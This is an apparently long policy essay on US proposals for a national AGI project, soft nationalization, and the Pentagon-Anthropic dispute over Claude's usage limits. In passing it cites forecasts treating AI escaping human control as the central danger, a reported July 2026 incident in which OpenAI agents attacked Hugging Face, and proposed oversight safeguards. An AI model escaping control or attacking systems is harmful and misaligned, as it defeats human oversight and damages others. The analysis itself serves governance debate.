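| Secrecy | Vetted staff at a secure site | About 250 people know the best model's full abilities | Not addressed | Protection for sensitive data, without general secrecy |
| Control of companies | A merger led by the government | Contracts, then joint management | Contracts, with control left open | Voluntary agreements |
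| China | Beat it, then limit who else can build superintelligence | Race and sabotage, with talks refused or delayed | Beat it | No specific policy |
| AI escaping human control | A main reason for the project | The central danger | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Most of the gaps in Genesis are excusable because a program for designing batteries and reactors does not need a plan for superintelligence. The gaps in the Commission's plan matter more because the Commission proposed a race to AGI.

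The Commission set no trigger for its program and wanted Congress to start immediately, citing a rivalry that could last for decades. In both scenarios, the government steps in after officials have seen what the latest models can do. The Commission's approach is defensible, because a government that waits for a frightening demonstration may be too late, and Aschenbrenner thinks an early start would be better. But without a trigger, Congress would have no agreed way to tell whether the program should grow, change or stop.

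The Commission's omission of security is stranger. It asked for contracts and priority supplies but not for better protection of the models. Aschenbrenner considers the risk of theft reason enough for a government project, and in *AI 2027* the President tightens control of OpenBrain because Agent-2 is stolen.

The Commission also ignored the danger of the AI escaping human control, which Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Barnett all treat as central. The AI Action Plan and the law creating the Pentagon's AGI committee address it, but they are separate from the proposals that officials compared to the Manhattan Project.

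Congress could have added rules on such matters later, but these matters can decide the outcome. *AI 2027* has one ending in which humanity survives and another in which it dies out, and the first would have become the second if two members of the Oversight Committee had changed their votes.

The Commission also differed from the forecasters in wanting contracts with many companies, while both scenarios include a merger in at least one ending. Its program most resembles the first government step in *AI 2027*, the defense contract of late 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland give that contract a DX rating, the priority the Commission had requested.

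### Who read the scenarios

Aschenbrenner's ideas were circulating in Washington before the Commission finished its report in October 2024. Axios summarized them on 23 June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), including his claim that superintelligence would become the country's most important national defense project. Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essay on X on 25 September. She had advised her father during his first term but held no office in 2024, and there is no public evidence that he read it.

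*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, links on one page to the essay, her post and the Commission's report. Readers were evidently starting to see the three as part of one trend, but that does not mean the essay led to the recommendation.

No commissioner appears to have publicly named Aschenbrenner as a source. Kuiken, who proposed the AGI idea, cited the risk of a Chinese surprise as the reason. Aschenbrenner's essay could have influenced the proposal, since it came out four months before the Commission finished writing. But OpenAI had been calling AGI its goal for years, and Levin and Maas had discussed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2020, so Kuiken could have combined these ideas independently of Aschenbrenner.

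The recommendation's content also suggests that the commissioners did not borrow closely from Aschenbrenner. They left out his main argument, which was about security, and the merger of the companies he described. Their most specific request, the DX rating, does not appear in his chapter on the government. They may still have picked up the general idea from people who had read him, but that would be very hard to prove or disprove.

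*AI 2027* came out too late to influence the Commission, but the Commission could have influenced *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they drew on trends, earlier forecasts, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they do not mention the Commission in the main text. The closest match is the DX rating, which anyone familiar with Pentagon contracts could have suggested. They say they chose that type of contract only to be concrete and were not confident in it.

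Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and he said so himself in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on.

That worry is prominent in *AI 2027*, where fear of DeepCent is the main argument against stopping. But in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His answer to Douthat may only reflect a view he already held. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, also adopted nothing recognizable from the scenario.

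The only clear case of borrowing is between the forecasters themselves, since Barnett and Scher say that they used Aschenbrenner's story.

### Whether forecasts can cause the project they predict

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks scenarios like these help AI companies. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he writes that many of AI 2027's talking points have caught on in Washington. He calls such work "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is close. Even a story that ends in extinction can help them raise money, because it presents their product as the most powerful technology in history.

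Forecasts could also lead governments to do what they predict. In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. An American official who believes this might want to start a national project first, and a Chinese official who hears about the American project might then do what *AI 2027* predicted. After the Commission's report, some members of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which Aschenbrenner has roots, worried that their community had contributed to an arms race by supporting him.

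Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the charge. They acknowledge that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true, but say they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope to be wrong. There is little reason to doubt them, since someone who wanted to promote a race would not have written the race ending. But a reader might still accept their warning that AGI is near and that China is close behind, then decide that the United States should hurry.

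Aschenbrenner's position is harder to defend. He says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project, not arguing for one. Yet in the same chapter he calls such a project "the only sane one" of the available options. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* fairly concludes that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. He also had a financial interest in AGI, having founded an investment firm focused on it, according to a biography published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), though he may have started the firm because he believed his own forecast.

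Forecasts can also prevent what they predict if they frighten people into changing course. Kokotajlo's group, now called the AI Futures Project, has tried to encourage this with a new scenario, *AI 2040*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending the right policy was worthwhile even if the audience probably would not listen.

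This answers the critics better than a disclaimer would, because it gives officials something to aim for besides winning. It also shows that the group hopes its stories will influence governments, so the group cannot dismiss the possibility that its first story influenced them in ways it did not want. The project has not happened so far, which is the best evidence that the forecast was not self-fulfilling.

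### How the predictions have held up

The US government does very little in *AI 2027* before late 2026, so most of the scenario's predictions about it cannot be graded yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), co-author Scott Alexander nevertheless already credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

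Alexander is judging his own team's work, and the scenario only loosely resembles what happened. Before the story's two endings, the government never makes OpenBrain withdraw a product that the public is already using, and OpenBrain works hard to stay on good terms with the White House. The scenario does better on who acts and how openly. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the executive branch to restrain the companies with little public explanation. In August 2026 the administration announced that it had finished a framework for frontier AI without disclosing its contents, Fortune reported.

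Some other predictions are specific enough to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the Defense Department would hire OpenBrain through an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules. The department signed one with OpenAI in June 2025, worth up to $200 million, more than a year before it expands such work in the scenario. The prediction that China would begin nationalizing AI research in mid-2026 looks worse, because the Chinese government had not announced any nationalization by late that year.

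Nationalization came up in Washington earlier than AI 2027 predicted, and for a different reason. In the scenario, officials first discuss it in February 2027, after seeing how well Agent-2 can hack. Defense Secretary Hegseth warned in early 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, that he could use the Defense Production Act against the company.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have also become less confident in their dates. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI will outperform the best human programmers. In their scenario the government reacts to what AI can do, so slower technical progress should also delay the government's response. If October 2027 passes without an Oversight Committee, they could still be right about the order of events. Critics will therefore need to know how capable the models are, as well as the date, before they can call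 the forecast a failure.

Aschenbrenner does not appear to have published a review of his predictions about government. He expected officials to ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, but the Commission recommended one in November 2024, before any of the frightening demonstrations that he thought would prompt the question. A demonstration of roughly the kind he had in mind came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By the end of November 2026, the leading AI companies had not merged, and there was no government AGI project. His forecast period for such a project runs until the end of 2028.

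## Nationalization or state sponsorship

None of the official proposals asked the government to buy or seize an AI company, so none is nationalization in the strict sense. The proposals are less clear about whether the companies would have stayed in charge of AI development, and two of the texts are too vague to settle the question.

### Where each proposal belongs

| | Draft order by Trump's allies, July 2024 | Commission, November 2024 | Federal land program, 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 |
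|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AGI the stated goal? | No, military AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who pays? | Unknown | Congress, no amount given | Developers and lenders, with Japanese money for Portsmouth's gas plants | Mostly companies | Mostly federal agencies |
| Who owns the result? | Unknown | Not stated | Companies, except for the land | Companies | Companies keep their models; ownership of discoveries undecided |
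| Who directs the work? | Unknown | Not stated | Companies, once the department has chosen them | Companies, apart from agencies' own programs | The department directs the research; companies direct their models |
| One project or several? | Several | One program, many contractors | Several sites | Many programs | One platform, almost 300 teams |
| Does it have legal force? | No | No | Yes, through orders and leases | No | Yes, over federal agencies |
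| Place on the scale | Too vague to place | At least sponsorship, with direction of suppliers | Sponsorship | Sponsorship | Sponsorship |

The land program is the easiest to classify as sponsorship. Biden's order attached conditions to the leases, but Trump removed them. The AI Action Plan is also sponsorship, although its proposal for priority access to cloud computers in an emergency would be a small step toward government direction.

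In the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department directs research at its own laboratories, as it always has. It has much less say over the AI companies, which still decide what models to build. By July 2026, the companies had pledged more than $800 million in cash, computing time and other help, so in some respects they are sponsoring the government. They may gain scientific data and publicity in return.

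The Commission's recommendation is the hardest to classify because two different contracts would satisfy it. An agency could sponsor OpenAI by paying it $1 billion a year for early access to its best model, while OpenAI trains the model, keeps the weights and sells the same product to everyone else. Alternatively, the agency could pay for a federal data center, specify the training run and take the finished weights. OpenAI's engineers would run the site for a fee, as DuPont's did at Hanford. The government would then control the work and own the model, though OpenAI's shareholders would still own OpenAI.

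The word "acquiring" fits the second contract better, but the Commission's list of companies to hire fits the first. Kuiken's explanation to Axios supports both readings. Under either contract, the government would in effect direct chipmakers and other suppliers, because the DX rating would require them to fill its orders first.

### The soft nationalization argument

Even a contract, the milder arrangement, might give the government more control over time, because a company that came to depend on federal money could find it difficult to refuse federal demands.

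*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) set out a broad version of this idea three months before the Commission's report. It contrasts total nationalization with soft nationalization, in which government control builds up gradually through many separate policies. Cheng and Katzke predicted soft nationalization but did not recommend it. Katzke later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*.

The paper sorts the possible policies into 13 groups, most of which run from mild to severe. In the group on management, officials might begin as advisers to a company. They could then join a committee that runs it with the executives, take seats on its board, and finally appoint its leaders, as the government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Joint projects range from an ordinary contract to a federal agency that absorbs the companies' AI teams. Other groups cover chips, customers,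 security clearances and shareholding.

One of their imagined cases shows how the policies might combine. In late 2029, American intelligence finds that China is building swarms of drones that can fight without human operators. The government pays AI companies for military work and requires them to devote substantial resources to it. It also requires security clearances for key researchers, places officials on the companies' boards, and introduces permits for the most advanced chips. These measures let the government influence who works on AI and what they build without buying any company.

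Cheng and Katzke give several reasons to doubt that Washington would choose total nationalization. Politicians believe that private competition gave the United States its lead. Google and Microsoft were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Most importantly, the government could probably get what it wanted without ownership. Even in their most extreme scenario, set in 2035, the government buys out only one biotech startup, whose AI has made it easy to design bioweapons.

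A reader of their essay objected that if officials became really frightened of superintelligence, the government would find a way around these legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials mainly care about certain uses of AI, such as weapons and hacking, and could control those while leaving the rest of the business alone. They also expected politicians to take years to become that worried and to try many of the milder policies in the meantime.

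The mildest policies listed as soft nationalization include requirements to report large training runs, which Biden's 2023 order already imposed without giving the government control of anything. If every such rule counts, the prediction of soft nationalization is almost certain to come true. The term is more useful when it means that the government has gained control over what companies build and release.

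After the Commission published its report, a commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* wrote that if Congress followed the recommendation on multiyear contracts, the government would soon provide a large share of revenue at the three biggest AI companies, which looked like soft nationalization. The commenter then reconsidered, because this outcome required at least minimal competence. The executive branch might instead practice an especially wasteful kind of sponsorship, choosing one company for political reasons, giving it a great deal of money under a vague contract and failing to supervise it.

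### How large the contracts would have to be

Anthropic published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public, so it is possible to estimate how much the government would have to spend to become an important customer. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which at that rate would come to about $67.8 billion a year.

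Suppose that all of this comes from private customers, which is slightly too simple, and that federal contracts are added on top. If *C* is private revenue and *s* is the share of total revenue that should come from the government, the contracts must be worth:

*C* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

A quarter of the total would be $67.8 billion × 0.25 / 0.75, or $22.6 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in all of 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Mint's growth figure for that year implies revenue of about $386 million in 2024. The same calculation gives very different results for the three years.

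| Government's share of Anthropic's revenue | Contracts needed in 2024 | Contracts needed in 2025 | Contracts needed at the late 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $43 million | $510 million | $7.5 billion |
| 25 percent | $129 million | $1.5 billion | $22.6 billion |
| 50 percent | $386 million | $4.6 billion | $67.8 billion |

The commenter's prediction was therefore reasonable for Anthropic when the Commission wrote. In 2024, the Pentagon could have provided a quarter of the company's revenue for less than the price of two fighter jets. By late 2026, providing that share would have taken more than 100 times the $200 million Pentagon contract that Anthropic once held. The prediction was never reasonable for Google. Its parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the Pentagon would have had to add about $117 billion a year in contracts to provide a quarter of the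 new total.

A federal program that spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project could still afford this kind of influence. Its budget would be $128 billion a year, enough to provide a quarter of revenue at five companies of Anthropic's present size. But Congress has approved nothing close to that amount, and the strategy gets more expensive each year that the companies' revenue grows rapidly.

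A quarter of revenue might not be enough, either. Lockheed Martin got about 73 percent of its sales from the US government in 2024. Anthropic would need about $183 billion a year in federal contracts to be as dependent on Washington. Lockheed also makes weapons that few private customers would want and that it cannot export without permission, whereas Anthropic can still sell Claude to banks and software companies if it loses a federal contract.

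A contract's share of revenue also doesn't show how much a company needs the cash. Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for the commitments it had made by then. If demand stopped growing, a federal contract worth 10 percent of revenue might decide whether the company could pay its suppliers, and the government could ask for a great deal in return. Contracts are therefore more likely to lead to government control of an AI company in a crash than in a boom. The Treasury got its majority stake in General Motors when the carmaker was bankrupt.

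### A central project with private owners

The government could also gain control by limiting companies' access to computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if Washington brought all American AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. In a footnote, she explains how the Defense Production Act might produce such a project without "literal nationalization":

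1. The President requires AI companies to accept government contracts on the ground that national defense needs them.
2. He also controls the distribution of the chips and other supplies the project requires.
3. The project takes so much of the supply that nobody else can train a frontier model.

The companies would keep their names, shareholders and existing products, but only the project could build successors to those products. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

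The second step would probably be the most difficult, because the Act requires the President to make findings on scarcity and defense needs before controlling the chip market. Those findings would be hard to justify for an ordinary AI program, which could buy chips like anyone else. The case would be stronger for a project that required most of the country's advanced chips, but opponents would ask why it needed so many. The pending House bill would add another obstacle by limiting these powers to emergencies.

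Hastings-Woodhouse then asks how such a project could be made less dangerous. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features:

1. Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can dissent without losing their jobs.
2. The project stops when risks pass an agreed limit, and its leaders must make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can block decisions such as training a new model.
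4. Internal auditors check the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival countries' progress and prepares for theft, military threats and attempts to seize power inside the project.
6. Engineers develop ways to verify international limits on AI, possibly with controls built into chips.
7. The board limits how much research AI systems may do on their own.

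She gives the most detail about the first feature. Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability and each time "effective compute" had grown by a set amount. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time it doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If a national project increased effective compute 500-fold, it would go through eight rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, four under Anthropic's and three under Google DeepMind's.

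Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency channel like CRITIC, which the government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These safeguards would work the same whether the government or private investors owned the companies, so the Commission could have asked for any of them without deciding who should own AGI. But they would depend heavily on the President, because a board can stop a dangerous training run only if the White House obeys it. Forethought also doubts that rules can restrain a very powerful project.

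### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of how far Washington would go was a dispute over two clauses in Anthropic's terms. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted that September that the model be available for all lawful uses. The company says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

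Hegseth then threatened to use the Defense Production Act. An order under the Act for a version of Claude without those limits would have been state control, because the government would have decided what the model did. It was also legally doubtful, because the Act's priority powers let the government have its orders for a product filled before other customers' orders, and Anthropic was not selling such a version to anyone. A court would have had to decide whether the government can force a company to make something new.

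Hegseth did not carry out the threat. On 27 February 2026 he and Trump announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. In early March he formally declared the company a supply chain risk. His department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in defense work. The earlier threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, which is hard to reconcile with banning it as too dangerous to keep.

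Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California rejected the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, because Anthropic had only enforced the terms of its contract. The judge also found that the department had violated the First Amendment by making an example of the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by 2 to 1. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

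Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have announced a decision by early December.

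The Pentagon has not softened its position. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that the company's terms prohibited weapons development and software for managing battles, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two Anthropic described to the court, and Michael did not explain the difference.

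Through the ban, the state directs defense contractors, who must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. It has so far failed to direct Anthropic itself, which has kept both limits. By its own estimate, the company lost billions of dollars in business because of the ban, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The military was also slow to stop relying on Claude, and reportedly used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

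This is evidence that contracts alone don't give the government control, but Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's money. A small company that sold mainly to defense contractors might have given in within a week. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to threaten any supplier whose model refuses tasks the Pentagon considers necessary, and the threat will be strongest against the companies that depend most on defense business.

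### Voluntary reviews, an accord and a task force

The administration has asked much less of AI companies in general than the Pentagon asked of Anthropic. In 2026 it issued an order for voluntary reviews of models before release, and companies that take part can still release their models. This is closer to sponsorship than to state direction, since a company could benefit from the government's help in finding dangerous flaws. The administration's framework for frontier AI, finished in August, may contain firmer conditions, but officials did not publish its contents.

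The export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June is also relevant to voluntary review. While the directive applied, the government was deciding whether a company could offer its product, which is a form of state control. It did this without an AGI project, a contract or a new act of Congress. Companies invited to a voluntary review will know that the government has this power.

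The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on the company's products. The Accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how models behave, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Trump described it as self-regulation by the industry and has ruled out federal AI regulation. The Accord appears to have no legal force, so it counts as sponsorship, although the government has contributed little beyond the President's approval.

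On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force of officials, although its name sounds like a new Manhattan Project. The others in charge are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Michael, the Pentagon official who wants Anthropic kept out of defense work. Clayton defended the effort, saying "the risk of not being first is high" (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026).

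The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. If that period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Force will also recommend better ways to respond to hacks and other incidents using existing government powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Trump's announcement gave it no authority over companies and no task of building AI. For now it coordinates a policy of sponsorship, though its report could recommend government direction. Clayton has mentioned financial regulation as a model, in which agencies and banks worked out risk rules together.

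On the day of the Accord, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in many official documents, so the task force is not necessarily about superintelligence in the usual sense. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the order does not set a new technical standard. It also explains why the Energy Department was calling Portsmouth a "super intelligence center" by November.

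### The case for public ownership

Sam Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project, an unusual view for the head of a company trying to build it. Two reasonable arguments for a public project are that it would not have to please investors and that voters could remove the politicians in charge of it. Altman's more specific idea, however, would leave AI companies private. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) says he has suggested that each leading company give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund.

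In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him saying that such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing". *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate its shares, that Anthropic was not taking part, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By 1 December the administration was also discussing a stake in Nvidia but had not formally approached the company, according to The Capitalist's *Analyst*, which cited Semafor. The administration had already taken nearly 10 percent of the struggling chipmaker Intel in 2025.

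A 5 percent stake would let the public share the profits but would give the government little control, because the other owners could outvote it on everything unless its shares came with special rights. Anthropic's offer price in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so 5 percent would have been worth about $75 billion, or roughly $220 for each American. Cheng and Katzke's mildest example of government shareholding starts at 10 percent.

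In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Spencer Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control something that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. He is concerned with who makes the decisions, so he does not think a share of the profits or a small public stake would be enough.

Ackerman begins with Anthropic's view that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He presents this as permission to harm up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller disasters legal. But it is fair to ask why a company should have such influence over where the government sets that threshold.

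### The case against it

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the free-market R Street Institute, opposes both outright nationalization and small government stakes. It argues that all such proposals assume AI is too important to leave to competition and decentralized experiments, and that the history of state control over communications and computing shows how much such control can harm innovation. This argument is stronger against a full takeover than against a non-voting 5 percent stake. Ackerman could also reply that competition is part of the danger, because a company that tests its model for another six months may lose customers to one that does not.

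The price would be another problem. At its offer price, Anthropic alone would cost about five times as much as a program that matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The government would receive a valuable company in return, but it would also inherit about $895 billion in spending commitments and a business that depends heavily on about 5,300 employees. If the best researchers disliked working for the government, they could leave and take with them knowledge it had paid for.

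The government might avoid paying for AI companies by regulating them so tightly that they had to do what it wanted, but this could also require compensation. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an online legal overview, describes the test courts apply, which comes from the 1978 Supreme Court case *Penn Central*. Judges consider how much money the owner has lost, whether the rule upset the expectations behind people's investments, and what kind of action the government took. An AI company that could no longer train new models because a federal project had taken all the chips would have a serious claim, usually much stronger than that of a company that had only lost a federal contract.

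Public ownership would also remove a check on the government. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with other customers and access to the courts. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have ordered its managers to remove the restriction, and the public might never have heard about it.

Supporters of nationalization can answer that the Constitution restrains the government more than it restrains private companies. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had to respect the First Amendment because the government had created it and controlled its board. A nationalized AI company would probably have similar duties, which OpenAI and Google do not have now. But those duties are difficult to enforce when surveillance is secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw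 out a case against a federal surveillance program because the people suing could not show that the government was monitoring them.
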